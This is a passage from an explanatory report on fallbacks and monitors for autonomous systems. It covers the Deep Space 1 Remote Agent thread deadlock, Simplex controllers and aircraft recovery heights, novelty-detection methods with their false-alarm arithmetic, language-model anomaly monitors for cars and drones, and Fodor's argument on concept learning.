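Most of the models also included an "unknown" mode, which was consistent with any behaviour. Unlike the three-label classifier described earlier, Livingstone could therefore infer that a valve had failed in a way nobody had foreseen. But it could do this only for the components in its model, which were all hardware and did not include the executive that sent the commands.

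If a quick repair failed, the executive requested a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious for a new plan to fix, Remote Agent would wait for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer program assumes spacecraft command*.

The experiment began on Monday 17 May. Engineers fed Remote Agent false readings that made a camera switch appear to be stuck, and it made a new plan that left the camera on. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, California time, it should have shut down the ion engine, but the engine kept running. The team on the ground detected the anomaly, according to a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reproduced in Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The executive had stopped issuing commands, while other parts of Remote Agent continued to run.

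*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that two of the executive's threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal from the other. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) explains how such an error arises. A thread checks whether anything has changed, finds that nothing has, and goes to sleep until the next signal. If the signal comes after the check but before the thread is asleep, the thread misses it. The programmer can prevent this by blocking interruptions between the check and the sleep.

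This error depended on such precise timing that it did not appear in more than 300 hours of system tests. Yet in 1997 Havelund and colleagues had found an error with the same structure in another part of the executive, using a tool that checks every possible order of events in a simplified version of the program. The designers therefore already had a concept of this kind of error, although Remote Agent did not.

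Livingstone's "unknown" mode probably made no difference, because Livingstone based its predictions on the commands the executive sent. The executive had not sent a shutdown command, so the models predicted a running engine. A much cruder check might have caught the problem, such as an alarm if the engine was still on some minutes after the planned shutdown. That check needs no model of the executive or of threads.

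Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software also had its own fault protection. Either that protection or a single command from Earth could switch off Remote Agent completely. Engineers had set Remote Agent to respond to hardware faults slightly before the flight software did, so that it could try to handle them first. On 18 May the spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team used the executive's low-level commands to find out more before ending the run.

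The programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the project decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. Remote Agent ran a new six-hour experiment on Friday with the error still in place and met its remaining test objectives.

During that run, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state became wrong. The error turned out to be harmless. Remote Agent's designers had known that a lost message could cause such an error, but considered a remedy outside the scope of the experiment.

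### Aircraft: handing control to something simpler

An aircraft in flight cannot switch off its equipment and wait, so its fallback has to keep it flying. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, a version of the two-controller design mentioned earlier. In Simplex, a run-time monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple, thoroughly verified one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older 747.

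Testing the complex controller for longer is not a practical alternative. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of airliners to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again, if nothing else is known about it. Meeting the target by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers rely instead on understanding almost completely how the software works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, but engineers can understand a small conventional controller.

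The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still save the aircraft. Engineers first work out the recoverable states, which are the combinations of height, speed and attitude from which the simple controller can return the aircraft to safe flight. The complex controller may stay in charge only if the aircraft is certain to be in a recoverable state when the simple controller takes effect, whatever the complex controller does until then.

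Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second. The handover takes 1 second, and the simple controller then produces a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s², so that those on board feel about three times their normal weight. For a descent speed v, a delay d and an acceleration a, the aircraft needs a height of

v·d + v² / 2a = 50 × 1 + 50² / (2 × 20) = 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 metres.

| Descent speed (m/s) | Height lost during the delay (m) | Height lost during the pull-up (m) | Height needed (m) |
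|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15.6 | 40.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 350 |

These figures assume that the aircraft descends no faster during the delay. But the complex controller is still flying the aircraft for that second and may be pushing it down. If it accelerates the aircraft downwards at 10 m/s², the aircraft loses 55 metres and ends the second descending at 60 m/s. Stopping that descent takes another 90 metres, so the monitor should hand over at 145 metres.

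The calculation also assumes flat ground. If the ground beneath the aircraft rises by 15 metres every second, the aircraft closes on it at 65 m/s. Even without the extra push, it needs about 171 metres, so the monitor needs a terrain map or a forward-looking sensor.

The formula does not include the reason for the descent. The complex controller may have a software error, or a pilot may have fainted. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses the same principle to protect human pilots. It continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, compares it with a stored terrain map and takes over at the last moment when the recovery would still clear the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the F-16 went into a dive, but the system recovered the aircraft.

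The Air Force has used the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is unusually good evidence for a fallback because it comes from real emergencies. The designers had this kind of emergency in mind, though they did not need to foresee what would cause each one. They made avoiding collisions the last of their three priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Otherwise, pilots who often fly low might have switched the system off.

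Learned controllers have less of a track record. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues applied a similar design to a neural network that taxis an aircraft. They surrounded the network with several kinds of monitor, and their demonstration system stayed safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is an easier case than flying because an aircraft on the ground can brake to a stop, but the network has to interpret camera images, and a check of height and speed cannot show whether it has done so correctly. A monitor can compare the network's estimate of position with satellite navigation, or test statistically whether an image resembles the training images.

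### What the monitor leaves out

A monitor that checks a few physical quantities can detect danger from many causes that nobody has thought of. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to define a safe region, so the protection system does not need a detailed model of the core. But the danger has to affect the chosen quantities early enough for the fallback to work. A monitor that measures only height and descent speed will not react if the aircraft is flying level towards another aircraft.

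Such a monitor would also prevent landings. At a descent speed of 3 m/s the formula requires 3.2 metres of height, so the monitor would pull the aircraft up just above the runway. The designers have to add an exception for landing, which means defining when an aircraft is landing. If that definition is wrong, the protection may be off when the aircraft needs it.

The numbers in the rule can also be wrong. If the handover in the first example really takes 1.5 seconds, an aircraft that starts it at 112.5 metres has only 37.5 metres left when the pull-up begins. It hits the ground at about 32 m/s, even though the monitor and the simple controller both met their specifications.

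Bloomfield and Rushby report that the assurance of modern aircraft has failed because safety requirements did not deal with every hazard, and that no accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met those requirements. Their example is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had not dealt properly with the possibility that this one sensor might be wrong, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Like a Simplex monitor, MCAS intervened automatically on the basis of a physical measurement. A fallback that can take control from a pilot can also cause an accident that would not have happened without it.

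In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods from guards that depend on machine learning. Conventional navigation can determine whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. A car's guard has to locate other road users, which usually requires learned perception. If the guard uses the same world model as the main system, it shares that model's errors, as Cruise's fallback did.

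Giving the guard its own perception helps only if the two systems fail in different situations. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret and nobody can feasibly test for independence.

Automatic emergency braking is simple enough to come closer to being assured by conventional methods, but it covers only some hazards. The American Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider a guard that puts a generous safety margin around every object without classifying it. Such a guard would have suited the unidentified object at Tempe, but it would still have to detect the object, and detection is difficult to assure.

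A crude guard also intervenes unnecessarily. Suppose a car's main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, which endangers the traffic behind. Bloomfield and Rushby would add an intermediate safety system that also detects an obstruction but changes lanes earlier, so that the guard rarely has to act. Because the car's safety does not ultimately depend on the intermediate system, that system can use machine learning.

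They also suggest using different guards in different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. That should reduce needless braking, but the car then needs a reliable way to recognise which conditions it is in.

Even a justified fallback can take up time needed for other work. Deep Space 1 went into a safe state after an anomaly on 6 May 1999, and recovery took about a week. The delay, and the need to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, left only one of the three weeks planned for Remote Agent. The team had to skip the 12-hour trial meant to build confidence before the main experiment.

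Some safe states are also safe only for a limited time. A spacecraft that must fire its engine to enter orbit around Saturn will fly past the planet if it stops to wait for instructions. Bernard and colleagues note that engineers traditionally design such critical sequences to continue through many faults, but that the cost has kept them from designing every sequence this way.

Fuel limits how long an aircraft can rely on a simple fallback controller. Suppose the controller can hold the aircraft in a level circle but cannot land it. With 40 minutes of fuel and a runway 25 minutes away, a pilot or another system has 15 minutes to take over. The definition of a recoverable state should therefore include the remaining fuel and how long help will take to arrive, as well as height and speed.

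## Novelty detectors: can a machine tell that a situation is new?

An aircraft's run-time monitor can rely on a few physical quantities, but a car's monitor must also use camera images and laser scans to determine whether the car's software can handle the scene ahead. Engineers build novelty detectors for this, which compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed it. Real novelties are rarer than that, so most alarms are false.

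### Three ways to score novelty

The simplest score uses the classifier's own output. If pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label k, the score is

1 − max pₖ,

so an input counts as novel when even the best label gets a low probability. This failed in the three-label example, where top raw scores of 4 and −6 both became 94%. Using the highest raw score instead keeps the two cases apart.

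Other detectors measure distance from the training data. Before a neural network chooses a label, it reduces the image to a list of numbers z, its learned representation. For each known class, engineers record the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d of a new input from the class is then given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

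If the numbers vary independently, this means dividing each number's deviation from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. Suppose a class has an average of (10, 10), with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The input (10, 16) is 6 units from the average, which is 6/4 = 1.5 standard deviations. The input (13, 10) is 3 units away, which is 3 standard deviations, so it counts as more novel even though it is closer. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

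Density models don't use labels. They use the training images to estimate p(x), the probability density of any image x, and the novelty score is −log p(x). In principle this is the most direct approach, since a novel image should be improbable under the model.

### Foreign images that looked more likely

In practice, density models can rate unfamiliar kinds of input as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three types of density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on, so a detector based on them would have treated the house numbers as especially normal.

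Simplicity accounts for much of this. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. Its remedy is to subtract the image's complexity, which an ordinary compression program can estimate:

score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits. With invented numbers, suppose a photograph of a dog takes 3 bits per pixel under the density model and 5 under the compressor, for a score of −2. A house number takes 2 and 2.5, for a score of −0.5. The house number is more likely under the model but now counts as more novel, because the model has less of an advantage over a general-purpose compressor. The corrected score did about as well as the best detectors of its time, or better. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based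 OOD Detection* (2021) notes the original problem with other pairs of image collections too.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a point can have high density without resembling a typical sample. For 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0, yet samples almost never come near that point. They lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of roughly e⁵⁰⁰. A plain grey image might similarly have high density and still look nothing like the training set. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue instead that the models estimate the densities wrongly. If they are right, better density models could solve the problem, whereas under the first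 explanation even a perfectly estimated density would be the wrong quantity to threshold.

### Noticing what is missing

Detectors based on the highest raw score work fairly well on standard tests, but according to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, they mainly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on vehicles responds to wheels and windscreens. A mattress has neither, so every label gets a low score, even though nothing in the network has responded to the mattress's own features.

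To test the idea, they identified the network's features that depended on the object in each photograph by blurring the object and recording which features changed. When they showed the network new kinds of object, weaker responses from these features accounted for most of the fall in the top score. In another test, familiar images strongly activated about ten features on average and novel ones about six.

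The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake on the road. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van shows fewer familiar features, which can cause a false alarm. If a mattress lies beside a car, the car's familiar features keep the score for the whole image high, so the detector can miss the mattress. Scoring each object separately would help if the software detects the mattress as an object.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest why unfamiliar features have so little effect. The raw score for a label is a weighted sum of the features, and training gives a weight near zero to any feature that doesn't help identify that label. Suppose the label "car" has a weight of 1 for wheels, 1 for windows and 0 for fur. Given a horse-drawn carriage, the network detects the fur, but its last step multiplies that feature by zero, so the carriage scores 2, the same as a car.

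COSTARR recovers some of this information by comparing an input with the average for its predicted class, both before and after the weighting, and combining the result with the raw score. For one class, raw scores averaged 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the most confident mistakes, so the two were hard to tell apart. Their COSTARR scores averaged 0.65 and 0.37. COSTARR also beat earlier methods in tests with 1,000 known categories, several outside image collections and five networks.

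New categories that resemble known ones remain the hardest to detect. A network can confidently mistake a new category for a similar one it knows, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Results therefore depend heavily on which new categories a benchmark contains. House numbers are easy to tell from dogs, but a patrol car holding back traffic looks very much like one that drivers may pass.

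### Blind spots in the representation

A detector that works from a learned representation cannot recover what the representation leaves out. Write E(x) for the representation of input x and s for the detector's score. If two inputs have the same representation, then

E(x₁) = E(x₂) implies s(E(x₁)) = s(E(x₂)).

This holds for any score s. Suppose a network learned to distinguish vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but its training never required it to distinguish a weaving patrol car from one driving normally. If its representation omits the weaving, the detector receives the same input for an ordinary patrol car as for one running a traffic break.

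*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes two ways a system can miss a novelty. A novelty is "imperceptible" if the world has changed but the resulting observation is not new, and "ignored" if the system doesn't treat it as new even though the world or the observation has changed. Better sensors or a richer representation can make an imperceptible novelty detectable. If the observation already contains the difference, engineers can instead change the novelty score or the detection threshold.

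*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) examines how to detect rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so no check of that gauge alone on a dry day can find the fault. Comparing the gauge with its neighbours over several days can reveal it, but existing methods of comparison struggled when a whole cluster of gauges failed together, for example after a dust storm, because the faulty gauges' readings matched.

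A richer representation also preserves differences that don't matter. Engineers want a detector to flag a traffic light on a lorry but not an unfamiliar style of shopfront. According to Tematelewo, most vision systems avoid part of this problem by looking for only one type of novelty, so a system built to find unusual objects may struggle with changes in lighting or viewing angle.

### When detection can be learned

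No detector can be good at finding every possible novelty, because any useful detector must accept some region of inputs as normal, and a new kind of object could produce inputs in that region. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which novelties matter.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector trained only on known categories can approach the best possible performance as its training data grows. They show that this requires, roughly, that a single detector can do as well as possible on known and novel inputs at once. This condition fails if the two kinds overlap. Suppose a sheet of cardboard (known) and a steel plate (novel) sometimes produce identical images. A detector that accepts those images misses some plates, and one that rejects them raises false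 alarms about cardboard. The training data contains no plates, so the detector cannot learn from it how to balance the two errors.

Fang and colleagues prove several impossibility results of this sort, but they also find that some of the conditions behind them may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data that is enough for every case the theory covers, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. The positive results are of limited help to a safety engineer, because they mean that enough data would eventually produce a good detector, but not that anyone can calculate in advance how much is enough.

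#### A guarantee and its conditions

Engineers can get a numerical guarantee if they have a second, unlabelled collection that already contains some novelties. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), by Liu and colleagues, shows how. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let α be the share of novel items in the unlabelled collection. For a threshold t, let K(t), N(t) and M(t) be the shares of known, novel and unlabelled items that score below it. The unlabelled collection is a mixture, so

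M(t) = (1 − α)·K(t) + α·N(t), and therefore N(t) = [M(t) − (1 − α)·K(t)] / α.

Engineers can measure M and K, so they can estimate how many novelties a threshold would miss without identifying a single one. Suppose α is 10%, and 98% of known items and 88.7% of unlabelled ones score below the threshold. Then

N(t) = (0.887 − 0.9 × 0.98) / 0.1 = 5%,

and the detector catches 95% of the novelties with 2% false alarms.

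The division by α makes the estimate fragile. If M(t) is really 89.2%, half a percentage point higher, the detector misses 10% of the novelties instead of 5%. With α at 1%, the same half-point error would change the estimate by 50 points. The number of items that each collection needs therefore grows very quickly as novelties become rarer:

n = (1 / 2ε²) × ((2 − α) / α)² × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))),

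where ε is the permitted error in the share missed and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With both at 5%, the requirement is about 315,000 items if 10% are novel, 35 million if 1% are, and 350 billion if 1 in 10,000 is.

The formula overstates how many items are needed. In the experiments, 10,000 items, 1% of them novel, were enough for the detector to catch 91% of the novel items on average, with 3% false alarms. When 5% of the items were novel, it still caught 91% of them, and false alarms fell to 0.4%.

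The conditions are harder to satisfy on a road. Engineers must know α or an upper limit for it, and future novelties must come from the same mixture as those in the unlabelled collection. So the guarantee covers novelties that nobody has labelled yet, but not a new invention or a new kind of roadworks that appears next year. It also puts no limit on false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. Among a million scenes:

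| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 527. The detector is still informative, because a scene that sets off an alarm is about 19 times as likely to be novel as the average scene. But novel scenes are so rare that almost every alarm is false. If the car assessed one scene a second, it would have a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

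Catching the remaining 5% of novelties would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,500 ordinary scenes.

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If it had to flag two scenes in a row before raising the alarm, and its errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%. But an odd shadow in one image is usually still there a second later, so the real improvement is much smaller. Waiting also takes time, and a car at 30 mph covers 13 metres every second. Tematelewo describes the same trade-off for weather stations, but their operators can combine several days of readings before they send a technician.

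A second check of a different kind can do more. Suppose a slower program reviews each alarm and confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 5,000 false ones remain, so about 1 in 60 of the remaining alarms is real.

### When to stop

Whether a car should stop for an alarm that is probably false depends on how much harm each choice can do. Let p be the probability that the car would mishandle the scene. Let C be the expected harm if it continues in such a scene, and S the expected harm of stopping, for example because another car hits it from behind or it blocks an ambulance. If continuing in an ordinary scene does no harm, the car should stop when

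p × C > S, or equivalently p > S / C.

After a single alarm from the detector above, p is at most 1/527, so stopping is worthwhile only if mishandling the scene would be more than 527 times as harmful as stopping. The true p is lower, because many new situations, like the carnival float in a side street, are harmless.

The rule becomes more useful with an option in between. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that C is 1,000 and S is 5. Slowing down costs 0.2 and prevents 60% of the harm. Treating every novelty as a scene that the car would mishandle, the expected harm is:

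| Evidence | p | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 5 | Continue |
| One alarm | 1 in 527 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 5 | Slow down |
| Alarm confirmed by the slower check | 1 in 60 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 5 | Stop |

An unreliable detector can still be useful if the first response to its alarms causes little disruption. With these numbers, slowing down is better than continuing once p exceeds 1 in 3,000, and stopping is better still once p exceeds 1 in 83. Slowing down also gives the slower check more time to finish.

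C is the weak point because nobody can estimate the harm from a hazard that nobody has thought of. Engineers have to choose a stand-in, such as the harm of hitting a pedestrian at the current speed. S is small at an empty kerb and very large on a level crossing, and it rises when a whole fleet stops at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

A figure for total harm also doesn't show who is harmed, which could be a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total harm is not enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe, partly because the car may transfer risk from some people to others in this way.

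### Language models as a second opinion

A conventional detector may miss a semantic anomaly, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry, but a person sees at once that these lights don't control anything. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about how things normally work, so researchers began to use them as monitors.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a monitor in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, and a language model assessed whether anything on the list might confuse the car. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, compared with 48% for a Mahalanobis detector and 30% for SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is.

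The test was lenient because it counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view. In the same simulated drives, the monitor raised false alarms on 12% of ordinary observations. If false alarms were independent, an anomaly that stayed in view for four observations would have a 1 − 0.88⁴ = 40% chance of being flagged by chance alone. On uneventful drives past working traffic lights, the false-alarm rate reached 46%.

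Most of the errors came from the list of objects, in which the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and overall false alarms fell from 22% to 8%. The language model could reason well about an accurately described scene, but it was poor at noticing errors in the description. It flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. The two methods therefore work better together than either does alone.

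The researchers also tried the idea on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. They added a distracting object, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the objects meant to confuse the robot and 16% of the harmless ones. It was worse at predicting when the robot would fail, partly because the robot failed about 30% of the time even without a distraction, often for no clear reason.

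### Planning for a slow answer

A detector may give a good answer too late for the system to act on it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast detector with a slow one for a small drone. The fast detector uses a language model only to turn each scene description into a list of numbers, which it compares with stored lists from earlier uneventful flights. If none of them is similar, it raises an alarm, and a larger language model starts to reason about whether the drone should carry on or land elsewhere.

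Meanwhile, the drone must stay within reach of every alternative landing site. Its planner therefore computes a path to each site and keeps all the paths identical for as long as the language model might take to answer. In practice, this makes the drone slow down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site that the language model chose. A planner that kept alternatives open but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that looked for an alternative only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

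The guarantee holds only if the delay stays within a set limit, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. On the real drone's computer, the fast comparison took about 0.03 seconds with a small model. Step-by-step answers over the internet averaged 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. GPT-4 was the more accurate model in a separate text-based test about air taxis, where it recognised 89% of dangerous anomalies and wrongly diverted the aircraft for 10% of harmless ones.

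Sinha and colleagues also tested a fast detector that compares camera images with stored ones, without using an object list. On simulated drives it caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. But the stored images included the same routes without the anomalies. When the researchers removed those images, false alarms rose to 57%, because the detector reacted to unfamiliar scenery. Its representation contained both a scene's meaning and its appearance, and the score could not separate the two.

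### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors use vision-language models, which take images as well as text and so don't need a separate object list. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 of these models on real driving images, half of which were anomalous. With a simple yes-or-no prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85%, but it missed 30% of the anomalies and took 25 seconds per image.

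The researchers then had a model describe the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before it assessed the whole scene. This raised the share of anomalies that Gemini 2.0 Flash detected from 62% to 90%, but took five queries and about 18 seconds per image. They used the method to label thousands of images, corrected many of the labels by hand and trained a much smaller model on the results. On 1,020 test images, the small model detected 91% of the anomalies with 94% accuracy, taking 0.08 seconds per image.

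That is fast enough for a car, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A model that Adejumo and colleagues fine-tuned also reached 94% accuracy on new variants of scenarios from its training set, but only about 73% on families of scenarios it had not seen, which was lower than without any fine-tuning. The drop might be smaller with Brusnicki and colleagues' real images, which are more varied than Adejumo and colleagues' generated clips, but a detector of unforeseen situations has to work on unseen families.

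Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time that a vision-language model needs from about 25 seconds to half a second, so that it could run beside a car's main software and trigger the car's fallback. On video clips from the British hazard perception test for learner drivers, the model caught 77% of the hazards, short of the researchers' safety target of at least 90%. It also raised an alarm on 47% of the normal clips, and 38% of its alarms on video were real, compared with a target of at least 80%.

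They also found that compressing the model could make it miss most hazards. One way of reducing its numbers to 4 bits had worked well on still images, but on video the share of hazards caught fell to 11%. Checking only overall accuracy would have missed this failure, because accuracy rose from 60% to 69% as the compressed model called nearly everything normal and most clips were normal.

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor (November 2026) judges what the car does. A vision-language model uses the start of a clip to predict whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. On 235 generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong responses, up from 54% when the same model simply judged the video. False alarms also rose, from 7% to 12%.

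The last column of this table applies the earlier base rate of 1 anomaly in 10,000 scenes to each result. The tests differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Delay | Real alarms at the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, fast detector | Simulated drives with correct object lists | 95% | 5% | 0.3 s | 1 in 530 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | Real images | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s | 1 in 350 |
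| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard perception videos | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s | 1 in 6,000 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated videos | 77% | 12% | 47 s | 1 in 1,600 |

Even the best of these would justify slowing down far more often than stopping.

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor typically takes 47 seconds, in which time a car at 30 mph travels about 630 metres, so it is more suitable for reviewing recordings. It could find events that the car's software never flagged, such as a drive through a closed lane, but its results are weakest on such events. In a variant of the test, it caught 93% of the cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 48% of those in which the car failed to react to a real hazard. The monitor also took ten seconds to process a clip of about five seconds on a data-centre processor, even with several clips running at once. A company that wanted to review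 all its driving would therefore need roughly two such processors for every car on the road.

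## Tests of concept learning: can a machine acquire the concept it lacks?

A novelty detector may flag a fire hose across the lane, but it doesn't identify the hose as full of water or recognize that a crew inside a burning building depends on it. For that, the car needs a concept of a charged hose, which includes its implications as well as its appearance. Without the concept, the car can manage by slowing down or stopping. A more capable machine might acquire the concept. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for fifty years about how even people could acquire new concepts, and researchers now use visual puzzles to test whether machines can.

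### Common sense written by hand

Early AI researchers tried to supply the concepts in advance. In the "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1985), Patrick Hayes proposed writing down everyday knowledge of the physical world as statements in formal logic, so that a program could deduce answers from them. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) recounts some early successes, such as deducing that a boiler may explode. Douglas Lenat, who led the best-known attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand, called the usual weakness of such programs brittleness. They worked within the cases their developers had in mind and failed abruptly outside them.

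Suppose a knowledge base contains the statement that gasoline causes a fire hazard, but nobody has entered a rule that connects "causes" with "has a tendency to". If somebody asks what gasoline has a tendency to do, the program returns nothing. This is dangerous in a safety system because people can easily mistake an empty answer for the absence of a hazard.

Learned representations handle inexact matches better because they store each concept as a list of numbers. In Summers Stay's example, "snow" is the sum of the lists for "precipitation" and "frozen", and "icy roads" is the sum of "frozen" and "road". To get from snow to icy roads, the program subtracts "precipitation" and adds "road". The same step takes it from rain to wet roads, although nobody entered that fact. Summers Stay calls such representations unreliable and poorly understood. The method can only combine components it already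 has, so where a missing component would come from remains an open question.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that a missing component cannot come from learning at all. His argument, which he developed from 1975 onwards, has three premises:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has, so it can learn only combinations of those.
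3. Most concepts that have a word of their own are not combinations of simpler ones.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. Fodor accepted that these concepts must be innate, notoriously including the concept of a carburettor.

A learner with the concepts "small", "red" and "round" can distinguish eight kinds of object. By joining these concepts with "and", "or" and "not", it can express 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses about which kinds are "daxes". Examples can teach it that a dax is anything small or red. But if daxes are really the magnetic objects, none of the 256 hypotheses expresses this, though one may still fit all the examples by coincidence.

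Collecting more examples doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d),

so a hypothesis that starts with P(h) = 0 stays at 0 whatever the data. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain that the same reasoning covers neural networks. The design of a network fixes which settings of its weights are possible, and training only selects among them.

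They nevertheless reject Fodor's conclusion. A mind or machine that can in principle carry out any computation has no expressive power left to gain, but because its time and memory are limited, it can use much less than it can express in theory. Similarly, a new Python program can be very useful even though it doesn't enable Python to express anything new. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, also argues that a learner can acquire concepts by testing hypotheses without circularity. It helps that many learning programs generate their hypotheses one at a time and need not represent a hypothesis before generating it.

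Whether a learner can find a concept in practice can depend on which parts of it the learner has already named. Suppose a language has 20 basic symbols and expressing a concept takes a string of 10. The learner has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, strings to search. If it already has a name for a part that takes six of those symbols, the concept becomes a string of five drawn from 21 symbols, which leaves only 21⁵, or about 4 million, strings. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* attributes much of people's ability to form complex concepts to this kind of reuse.

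Premise 2 is a useful warning for safety engineers even if the conclusion is wrong. If the sensors or the learned features omit something, as the three features above omit "magnetic", no amount of training on the same inputs will supply it. If the inputs do contain it, the system still has to find the right combination in the time it has.

### Starting with an empty symbol

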